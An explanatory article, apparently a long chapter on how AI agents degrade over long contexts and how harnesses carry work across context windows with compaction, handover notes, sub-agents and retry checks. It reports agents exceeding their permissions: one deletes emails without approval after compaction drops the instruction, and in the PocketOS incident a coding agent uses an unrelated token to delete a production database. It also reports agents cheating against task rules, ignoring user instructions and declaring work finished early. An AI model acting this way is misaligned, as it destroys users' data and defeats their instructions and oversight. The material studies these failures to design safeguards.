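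Cached text also expires. If the cache expires while the agent waits for a slow test suite at step 150, the harness has to write 750,000 tokens again, which costs about $9 on Fable 5.1. Within a segment, it would have to rewrite at most 110,000 tokens, for about $1.40.

### Accuracy before the window is full

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known early study of the soft limit, tested models with a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. According to a summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or end. The same pattern appeared when the models had to look up a value in a long file of keys and values.

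*HELMET* (2024) extended this work to inputs of 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern. Models generally did best with the most recent text and had trouble recalling facts from the middle and the earlier parts. On long inputs, they often did worse with facts at the very start than with those in the middle.

In the forty-module job at 1,000 tokens a step, the discovery about UTC at step 5 is in the first 5% of the prompt by the time the agent reaches module 31. The 2023 result suggests this is a good place for it, but the 2024 result suggests the opposite. The models tested are all old now, so neither result is a safe guide to current agents.

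Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. "Context rot" has since become a common name for the problem.

Failure to find the relevant passage doesn't fully explain why models do worse on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when a model could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, its performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input got longer. Performance dropped similarly when the researchers put the evidence immediately before the question, so the evidence's position can't fully explain the drop either.

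To fix this, the researchers had the model recite the evidence it had found before solving the problem, which turns a long-context task into a short one. Starting a fresh segment from a good handover note works similarly, except that the evidence is chosen before the problem comes up.

### Agents with long histories

Question-answering tests give the model all its text at once, whereas an agent accumulates text as it works. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web-browsing tasks into two parts, the second of which relied on a detail from the first. For example, the user might ask for hotels near an airport and then for restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated browsing until the context reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens, and they left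 the browser on the last unrelated website.

Without the inserted records, agents completed 40 to 50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. Chung and colleagues summarise the overall result as a fall to less than 10%, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, still completed 21.2%, down from 46.2%.

Much of this loss probably came from the interruption. Success fell sharply as soon as the history contained any unrelated browsing, and in most of the runs where an agent never got back to the right website, it carried on with the last unrelated task. One agent that should have been looking for a map of a Six Flags park kept searching for restaurants on Yelp. The result is a good reason to clear the history between unrelated jobs, but it is weaker evidence about the forty-module job, where every step serves the same goal.

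Zeng and colleagues kept the goal fixed and enlarged the environment. In one task, the agent had to collect exam dates from a university's course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers could enlarge this environment by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. They measured an environment's size by the number of tokens an agent would need to read. At each size, they ran five versions of each of the 15 tasks, and a program checked the final result.

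| Model (context window) | 8K to read | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (130K) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The hard limit accounts for some of the decline in Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the decline in Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's runs in the 128K environments averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window, yet it succeeded a third as often as in the smallest environments.

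But a bigger environment with more courses also has more exams to enter and more chances to get one wrong, so the table combines the effects of length and extra steps. In Mittal's experiments, trimming the history made things worse, which suggests that the extra steps could matter a great deal.

Zeng and colleagues also let the models write short programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, which kept the intermediate output out of the context. GPT-5.2's runs in the 128K environments fell from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens, and its success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 21.3% to 30.7%. The shorter context may have helped, but a program that goes through every page of a catalogue is also more thorough than a model that decides page by page whether to continue.

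### *Staying on Task*

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) came closer to measuring how length affects each small piece of work. The Nvidia researchers gave models long lists of records and asked them to process every record in a single reply. The model had to do arithmetic, sort short lists of identifiers, look up words in a dictionary or transform a table.

Each of the four tasks came in three formats, four levels of difficulty and six lengths, with five documents per combination, for a total of 1,440 documents per model. In the arithmetic, sorting and lookup tasks, the records were numbered and in order, numbered but shuffled, or in order without numbers. The lengths ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, split roughly equally between input and output.

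The main score is the share of records that are exactly right. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate, this share would be the same in long and short documents. Averaged over seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), the share fell by 62.8% between the shortest and longest documents.

| Model | Records correct at 4K | Records correct at 128K | Documents with no errors at 128K |
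|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |

Some of this decline comes from the scoring. In documents without record numbers, leaving out one record shifts all the later answers, and the scoring program marks them wrong even if the model processed them correctly. Longer documents have more records after the omission, so more answers are marked wrong.

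DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors were very unevenly spread. It got through a document without an error 41 times, although its average accuracy was only 55%. A document can contain hundreds or thousands of records, so a model that made mistakes at random would almost never do this, even at 96% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Flash must have handled some kinds of document almost perfectly and others very badly. In the longest documents, it got 96.1% of the arithmetic records right but only 26.2% of the table entries.

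Models also seemed to lose their place more than they forgot what to do. In the sorting task, they often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Removing the record numbers from the longest documents cut accuracy by about 65% in sorting and lookup, but by only 16% in arithmetic. Willette and colleagues recommend giving items stable numbers, saving output in chunks and splitting long jobs into smaller, simpler units. In the forty-module job, for example, the agent could mark off modules on a numbered list as it goes.

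Unlike agents, the models in this test had no tools and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A coding agent asked to sort thousands of lists would write a script. The effect might also be much weaker with reasoning on, as with self-conditioning. The researchers left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, which in trial runs often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification.

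### When more context helps

Qiu and colleagues found almost no decline in comprehension as context grew. They ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,000 coding scenarios with nominal context lengths from 10,000 to 1 million tokens. The average comprehension score stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every length. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites the study as evidence that agents get worse over long conversations, but leaves out these flat scores.

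The study suggests that an agent with good search tools can work in a large project without reading most of it, but the flat scores don't show that agents can use a million tokens reliably. An agent usually began with little more than a project's introductory file and a list of file names, then searched for what it needed. Each model averaged between about 10 and 19 turns per session, and the harness kept compressing the history, so a large project didn't necessarily produce a long prompt. The comprehension score is also an average of measures such as the variety of tools used, consistent naming and readable code, and it could stay high even if the finished program didn't work.

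*EdgeBench* (2026) compares window sizes more directly. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. In both cases the agent could keep files and notes outside its context. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. For this model, the benefit of having more history available outweighed any harm from carrying it.

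This is compatible with context rot, because an agent's own history, unlike irrelevant padding, contains information the agent still needs. The best session length depends on how much of that history the agent needs, how well the model performs with the rest in its context, and how much information a handover loses.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) attempts to calculate when splitting an agent's job is worthwhile. In a pilot experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, attempted problems preceded by up to 64,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. According to the fitted curve, failures become more common after about 27,000 tokens. If each step adds 400 tokens, an agent reaches that point at step 67. But splitting the job is worthwhile only from step 103 if a handover reduces the chance of success by 2%, and from step 131 if it reduces it by 5%.

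Those numbers apply to one small model with reasoning set to low, and the handover overhead is assumed. With 5,000 tokens a step, the same bend would come at the sixth step, so it probably makes sense to count tokens as well as steps when planning segments.

Stronger models may work well with much longer histories. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks and improves its work using its own notes. Millions of tokens don't fit into its window, so this claim describes the model together with whatever carries its work from one window to the next. It doesn't show that the model is as accurate with a full window as with a nearly empty one. None of the studies above tested Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

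### Symptoms in a session

The most clearly measured symptom is repeating the same failed action. Chung and colleagues counted a run as a loop if the agent was still repeating itself when it reached the step limit. Loops occurred in 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 43% of o4-mini's, but in only 17% of Claude 3.7's. The instructions told the agents to recognise loops and try something else, but most agents that got stuck retried the same action until the end. The mix of errors showed no clear trend with context length, so long histories seem to have made failure more common without making loops a larger share of failures.

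Malformed output is another symptom. Mittal found that 21% of runs contained at least one turn that the harness couldn't interpret as a valid action, and this became more common as the number of steps increased.

The evidence that agents re-read files more as the context window fills is weaker. Qiu and colleagues describe tool logs in which agents, after about a dozen turns, increasingly re-read the same files and repeated failed tool calls, but they don't report how often. Re-reading isn't always a mistake. The extra tool calls that Zeng and colleagues measured came mostly from models with small windows, which had to fetch text that was no longer in context. An engineer who sees an agent open module 3 for the fourth time should first check whether the file is still in its prompt.

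Agents may also stop searching too soon. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the number of tool calls levelled off once there were more than about 96,000 tokens to read, even though larger environments contained more to check. In one run, the agent had to find certain items in a shop that had more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and concluded that there were none.

Most of the direct evidence on ignored instructions consists of examples. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes a session that starts with a rule against keeping login tokens in a particular kind of browser storage. The agent then reads a long security guide, several files and a test log, and later stores a token there, although the rule is still in its context. This is an illustration, and Thoughtworks gives no figures for how often it happens. Zeng and colleagues give a similar example from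 an actual run, in which the agent changed the column names in a file after the user told it not to.

Wang and colleagues found a growing share of memory errors on longer tasks. This is the nearest thing to a measurement, but it doesn't show whether the forgotten text was still in the context window. The remedy depends on that, because repeating a rule near the end of the prompt might help if the model is overlooking it, but a rule that the harness has deleted must first be recovered from outside the context.

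## How work is carried from one context window to the next

When a session outgrows its context window, the harness can delete the bulkiest parts of the history, replace the history with a summary, or start a new session from a written note. It can also keep bulky material out of the main context from the start by giving work to a sub-agent or leaving text in files. Agents can usually rebuild lost results from the files they have been working on, but they often cannot recover a lost instruction.

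### Dropping old tool output

File contents and test logs often take up much of an agent's history, and the mildest method removes only those. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, built a version of this into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder, provided this frees at least 20,000 tokens. The names and arguments of the old tool calls, the user's instructions and the agent's own messages all stay in the prompt.

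At module 20 of the forty-module job, the agent could still see that it had run the tests for module 1, but not the output. Its discovery that the new library returned UTC would survive if it had written a message about it, but would be lost with the test log if it had only fixed the code. It could recover most other losses by opening a file or running a test again.

Clearing old output doesn't require a model call, but it stops the provider from reusing its cached computation for everything after the change, so it makes sense to clear output in large batches. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a 29% improvement on an internal search test after clearing old results. In their own experiments, adding this method to ordinary summaries made little difference to scores.

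### Compaction

Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary. Most harnesses do it when the context window is about 90 to 95% full. They ask the model to summarise its work, then start a new context with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.

Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction harms performance on three kinds of long task: replicating research papers, rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and training a small language model. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well at the lowest threshold as at the highest, where they compacted only once or twice. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on replicating papers at the lowest threshold and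 about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

The model that writes the summary can also affect performance. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Each score comes from three papers with two runs per paper, so only large differences are meaningful.

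Salle and colleagues call such tasks compaction-friendly, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is on disk. The forty-module job is similar, because the agent can inspect the modules to see which ones it has converted. Compaction does much worse when the answer depends on nearly all of the text. Salle and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent built on GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on a set of research questions, but 0.1 on a task that required almost every line of the input.

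### Rules that disappear

In the program-rebuilding task, the user's first message contained three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or base its version on the original. The summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints, but on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two.

Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 and left out all three in 80% of its summaries. This difference may explain part of the increase in omissions over a run, because models that compact more often contribute more of the later summaries. But a rule missing from one summary is also unavailable to the model when it writes the next.

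Agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the rules missing from their summaries don't explain why the cheating began. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the omissions, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of things the agent was told not to do or touch. An instruction like "keep the names of public functions unchanged" would therefore be much more likely to be lost than "convert module 25".

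*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such losses can change what an agent does. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, was asked to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%).

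*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern with seven models and nine tasks. The models never broke a rule while it was in the full context, but did so in 30% of runs after one compaction. A separate check of the summaries from five of the models found that they never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did so in 38% of runs when the summary had lost it. When Chen removed the rule from one model's summaries by hand, violations rose to 60%, and restoring it brought them back to zero. This is good evidence that the missing text caused the violations.

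The rules most at risk were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit. Compaction raised violations of these policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing personal data, by only six. Models tend to follow general safety rules even if nobody states them. The effect also depends on the summary's length limit. When Chen cut that limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

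Estimates of how often rules survive vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, only 17% of the constraints they inserted into long histories survived, compared with the 81% in real coding sessions. They mostly tested smaller open-weight models, and many of their histories were assembled from separate conversations, so the inserted rule often had little to do with the surrounding text. The 81% also includes descriptions of what to build, which are easier to keep than constraints.

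To fix this, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing constraints into a separate list, which the harness added to each summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints. On two-choice questions, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%.

Chen had the harness reinsert the exact rule after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Putting the rule in the system prompt also prevented the loss, because the harness didn't summarise the system prompt. In the forty-module job, the user's rules belong there from the start. Having the user repeat a rule after compaction is less reliable. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user did this in the next message.

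### Anthropic's harness for fresh sessions

A fresh session starts with none of the previous session's history, so anything it needs must already be in a file or in its starting instructions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness that works this way. One of its examples is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

Anthropic designed the harness to prevent two failures that occurred even with Claude Opus 4.5 and compaction. In the first, an agent tried to build the whole application at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session had to guess what the undocumented code was for, and could spend much of its time getting the application to work again. In the second, which happened later in a project, an agent in a new session saw that many features already worked and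 declared the job done.

The first session in Anthropic's harness therefore prepares the project for later ones. An initialising agent writes a start-up script and a progress file, and makes the first commit in Git, which stores successive versions of the code. The agent also expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features. Each has a description, steps for testing it, and a flag that initially marks it as failing. The steps for the "new chat" button include clicking it and checking that an empty conversation appears.

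The harness stores this list as JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it, according to the AI Engineer page for a 2026 talk on the harness. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that Anthropic also gave the agents tools for testing the application in a browser.

In every later session, the agent starts from the progress file and the Git history. It works on one feature, leaves the code clean enough for another developer to continue, and records what it did. Limiting each session to one feature makes the agent less likely to run out of context halfway through. The feature list makes it harder to mistake a partly working application for a finished one, because when 150 features pass, at least 50 are still marked as failing. If a session leaves a mess, the next one can return to the last good commit.

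### A handover note for the forty-module job

The conversion job could use the same structure, with forty modules in place of the features. After the fifth segment, the handover note might look like this:

```
HANDOVER AFTER SEGMENT 5

Goal:   Convert modules 1-40 to the new library, run the full
        test suite, submit one change for review.
Rules:  (user's exact words)
        "Keep the names of public functions unchanged."
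        "Do not edit the tests."
State:  Modules 1-20 converted, commit 8f3c2a1.
        Modules 21-40 not started.
Tests:  Modules 17-20 tested at 8f3c2a1: 96 passed, 0 failed.
        Modules 1-16 not retested since their own segments.
        Full suite not run. Output in logs/segment5.txt.
Known:  New library returns UTC, old one returned local time.
        Use to_local() from module 1.
        One test in module 3 fails at random, and did so
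        before the conversion.
Tried:  Replacing the shared date parser. This broke module 9,
        so the change was reverted.
Open:   Module 6 reaches a function in module 38 through a
        temporary wrapper. Remove it after converting 38.
Next:   Modules 21-24.
```

A shorter note might replace the three lines on testing with "all tests pass". If segment 5 had changed `to_local()` in a way that broke module 4, that claim would be true only of the four modules the agent had just tested. When the full suite failed in segment 10, the agent would probably look for the fault first in modules 37 to 40. The longer note would show that module 4 had not been retested since the first segment. The harness can fill in the test counts and commit number itself, so they don't depend on the model's account.

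Omitting the failed attempt with the date parser would mostly waste time, because the next agent would break module 9 again and see the test fail. Other omissions would produce no error. Without the line about module 38, the wrapper would stay in the finished program, and every test could still pass. If the rule about function names were missing, the agent might rename a function and update every use of it in the program, and only people whose own programs call that function would notice.

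Paraphrasing can be just as harmful. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. Copying the user's rules word for word is therefore safer.

### Whether newer models need fresh sessions

Anthropic had to reset Claude Sonnet 4.5's context because compaction alone didn't stop the model from wrapping up its work early. Compaction shortened the history but didn't give the agent a clean start. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need the resets.

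With Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also stop dividing the work into one-feature segments. In a test build of a music-production program, the coding agent worked coherently for more than two hours without these divisions. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. Anthropic kept a separate planning agent, because without one the coding agent started without a specification and built fewer features. It also kept a testing agent, which found, for example, that the record button did not capture any sound.

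These builds therefore no longer seem to need forced resets, but they still need written plans. This also explains why Opus 4.5 failed with compaction in November 2025 but managed without resets a few months later. The first time, it had only a short request to work from, while the second time it had a detailed specification and another agent checking its work. The evidence comes from a few builds by one company, so it doesn't show that resets never help newer models.

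OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows by compacting its history. OpenAI said the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, though The Decoder notes that the company gave no details of the workloads.

Newer models seem to cope better with repeated compaction. Salle and colleagues found no decline in GPT-5.4's scores after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's scores began to fall after about eight. They couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 writes better summaries or has had more training in continuing from them. GPT-5.4 still omitted an average of 1.76 of the three rules per summary, so good scores after compaction don't guarantee that the agent retains its instructions.

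### Sub-agents and context folding

A main agent can also hand a piece of work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only a conclusion. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's guidance, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return 1,000 to 2,000. In the forty-module job, a sub-agent could search the whole program for uses of the old date functions and return a list of files and line numbers, so the main agent wouldn't have to read files that don't use them.

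The main agent also can't see how the sub-agent reached its conclusion. If a sub-agent stopped after the first 100 products in a shop, as in the earlier example, and returned only "no matches", the main agent would have no reason to doubt the result. A better report would include what the sub-agent searched and what it left out.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that sub-agents improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to divide its own work in a similar way. The model can open a branch for a subtask and close it by writing a short result. The harness then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the history but keeps the result.

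A branch starts with everything in the main thread, including the user's rules. An ordinary sub-agent may receive only what the main agent puts in its instructions. Folding also happens at the end of a subtask, whereas compaction can interrupt one halfway through.

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model and compared folding with other ways of managing its context. They tested it on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The folding and summary agents could use up to ten windows of about 32,000 tokens each.

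| Trained agent | Context limit | Research questions | Software problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps full history | 327K | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarises when full | 32K | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folds, with the same training method | 32K | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds, with additional training signals | 32K | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The best folding agent beat the summary agent by 9.3 percentage points on research questions and 3.0 on software problems. Much of this lead came from additional training signals that penalised the model for doing bulky work in the main thread or straying from a branch's subtask. With the same training method, folding led by 4.0 points on research questions, which is only six of the 150 questions, and by 1.4 points on software problems.

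Before any of this training, the model scored lower with folding than with the full history, at 42.0% against 47.8% on research questions and 49.2% against 55.2% on software problems. It apparently had to learn when to open a branch and what to bring back. After the full training, its main thread averaged about 8,000 tokens, although the model processed more than 100,000 in total on the research questions.

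### Retrieval from stored files

If the harness stores the full history outside the context, the agent can look up what a summary left out. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the model can retrieve a chosen part of the stored log, such as the events just before an action. Irrational Exuberance describes a simpler setup in which a company's internal agents can open the previous context window as a file after compaction.

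Saving the full history to disk can preserve everything, but the agent still has to look in the right place. When Salle and colleagues did this and included the file's location in the summary, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 replicated papers about as well as with the summary alone, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Retrieval works best for details the agent knows it needs. If the note mentions a failed test in module 14, the agent can search the log for the output. But if the note omits a rule about function names, the agent has nothing to prompt a search and could convert all forty modules without looking for the rule.

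## How a check between segments contains an error

A handover note can also pass on a mistake. If segment 2 of the forty-module job delivers a broken module 7 and the note lists it as converted, later segments will build on it until something stops them. A mistake's failure radius is how much work, data or outside state it can spoil before then.

After an error, the agent has to redo work. When segment 6 fails its check, the harness discards modules 21 to 24, or about 40 steps. If a single session runs for 400 steps and fails a test at the end, all 400 are suspect until someone finds the error. An error also spoils later work that relies on it. Suppose module 7 contains a faulty date function that five later modules use. The agent may have adjusted those modules until their tests passed, in which case repairing module 7 would break them again.

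A check after each segment limits both kinds of damage, but it can't undo an email, a payment or a deletion. The harm from outside actions depends on what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone can reverse those actions. The length of the segment makes no difference, because a single step can cause the harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations and payments. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing.

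The agent encountered mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. With a single request, the agent deleted the production volume, and apparently its backups, within nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

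Crane wrote the post after restoring a backup that was three months old. Railway later recovered the full database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Deletions through Railway's programming interface also took effect at once, while customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

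Shorter segments would not have prevented this, because even a check after every step would have come after the deletion. A token limited to staging would have made the request fail, and a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible. Crane draws a similar conclusion about the agent's written rules, one of which prohibited destructive Git commands that the user hadn't requested. Instructions in a prompt are advice, so the systems that carry out the action have to enforce them.

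Segments make it easier to grant permissions narrowly. In the forty-module job, only segment 10 has to submit anything, so the harness can withhold permission to submit from the first nine. A segment can also prepare an outside action that runs only after passing a later check. Railway's staged changes similarly let a user review a batch of proposed changes to a project before any of them takes effect.

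### Retrying a segment or the whole job

Within those limits, a check's value depends on what the harness does when a segment fails it. If each of the ten segments has a 90% chance of being correct (about 99.7% per step), the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, the same as for a single 400-step session.

*GraphFlow* (2026) reports a pilot in which an automated workflow successfully created orders in a health-record system 97.08% of the time. If failures were independent, ten such calls in a row would all succeed only about 74% of the time.

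Now add a perfect check, which accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one, and let the harness rerun a rejected segment from the last accepted state. With *m* segments, a success rate of *p* per attempt and up to *K* attempts per segment, the whole job succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ]ᵐ

Suppose each attempt at a segment fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the check catches every failure. With up to three attempts, a segment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, so all ten segments succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. A segment needs 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 attempts on average, so the reruns add about 11% to the work.

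The harness could instead check only the finished job and rerun all of it after a rejection. The chance of success is then

1 − (1 − *p*ᵐ)ᴷ

Allowing up to three attempts at the whole job gives a 72% chance of success and takes about 2.1 full runs on average. Reaching 99% would take up to 11 attempts. Rerunning the whole job is so much worse because a mistake in segment 6 throws away nine good segments along with the bad one, and the next run can go wrong in any of the ten.

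Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested this kind of rollback on GPT-6 Astra. Each task was a chain of 16 calculations with very large numbers, each starting from the previous result. Without checks, the model completed 51 of 100 chains correctly, close to the 45% expected from its measured error rate of 4.9% per step. On another 100 chains, the harness checked the result after every four steps and reran any group of four that was wrong. Of these, 99 were correct, and each chain used the equivalent of about 25 model calls, compared with 16 for an unchecked run.

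The check in this experiment was unusually good because a program could combine the four calculations into one and compute the right answer directly, which isn't possible for converting a module. The advantage was also smaller on a more ordinary task. Zhao and colleagues linked school-competition mathematics problems into chains of 16, and GPT-6 Astra solved 65 of 70 chains in a single call. It solved all 70 when it worked on one problem at a time and a model checked each answer.

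### Checks that miss mistakes

Most checks let some wrong outputs through. Let *β* be the chance that a check accepts a right output, and *α* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is rejected with probability

*ρ* = 1 − *pβ* − (1 − *p*)*α*

and a segment comes out right within *K* attempts with probability

*pβ*(1 − *ρ*ᴷ) / (1 − *ρ*)

If the check catches 70% of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one, *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 1. With up to three attempts per segment, each segment is right 96.7% of the time, and all ten are right about 72% of the time. Unlimited retries would hardly change this, because the harness can't retry a wrong output that the check has accepted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that an imperfect check performs almost like a perfect one with few attempts, but that with many attempts the success rate levels off at a ceiling that depends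 on the check.

A better check raises the ceiling. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is right by *β*/*α*. In the example, one check raises the odds from 9:1 to 30:1. A second check of the same quality would raise them to 100:1, and the chance of finishing the whole job correctly to about 91%.

That calculation assumes that the second check misses different mistakes from the first. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the case where they miss the same ones. Some mistakes are easy for the agent to make and hard for any check to detect, and these make up a larger proportion of the accepted outputs after each additional check. If both checks in the example missed exactly the same mistakes, the second would add nothing to the 72%.

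Retries can do harm on a segment that the agent can't do at all. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that each new attempt gives a wrong output another chance to pass. If every attempt is wrong and the check accepts 30% of wrong outputs at random, the chance that a wrong output passes is 30% with one attempt, 66% with up to three and 97% with up to ten. The harness would report success in the same way however many attempts were made, so the record of a segment should include that number.

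*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) provides some evidence of this with code. It examined what happens when a harness generates programs until one passes its unit tests, which are small tests of individual functions. Easy problems need only a few attempts, so most later attempts go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized wrong programs that passed, additional attempts soon brought smaller returns and eventually negative ones.

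Checks can also reject good work. If the harness then starts the segment again, the main loss is time. If it asks the agent to fix an output that was already right, the agent may break it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, includes this in a formula for the reliability of a step after a check and one round of repair:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Here *c* is the share of mistakes the check catches, *r* is the share of caught mistakes the agent then fixes, *f* is the share of correct outputs the check wrongly flags, and *b* is the share of wrongly flagged outputs the agent then breaks.

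Dastidar measured these rates in a business-analysis agent as it edited spreadsheets. The check recalculated each spreadsheet with separate software, and a small model compared the results with the instructions. The check flagged eight of the 40 faulty spreadsheets and none of the 357 correct ones, and the agent repaired six of the eight. At those rates, the chance of completing the ten-segment job would rise only from 35% to 41%. The figures come from the company that makes the agent, and eight flagged spreadsheets are too few for a precise estimate of any rate. But a catch rate of 20% in a production system suggests that 70% is not a safe default.

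### Mistakes that recur

A retry helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. If an agent misreads the migration guide in the same way each time, even a perfect check will reject all three attempts, and the chance of finishing the job drops back to 35%. If half of the failing segments fail on every attempt and the other half fail at random, the chance is about 60%.

The check still helps in these cases because the harness stops and reports a problem. In the table, each segment gets up to three attempts unless the first column indicates otherwise.

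| Arrangement | Finishes correctly | Stops and reports a failure | Finishes with a hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no check | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Up to three runs of the whole job, perfect final check | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Ten segments, perfect checks | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Ten segments, checks catch 70% of wrong outputs | 72% | under 1% | 28% |
| Ten segments, perfect checks, half of failures recur | 60% | 40% | 0% |
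| Ten segments, perfect checks, all failures recur | 35% | 65% | 0% |

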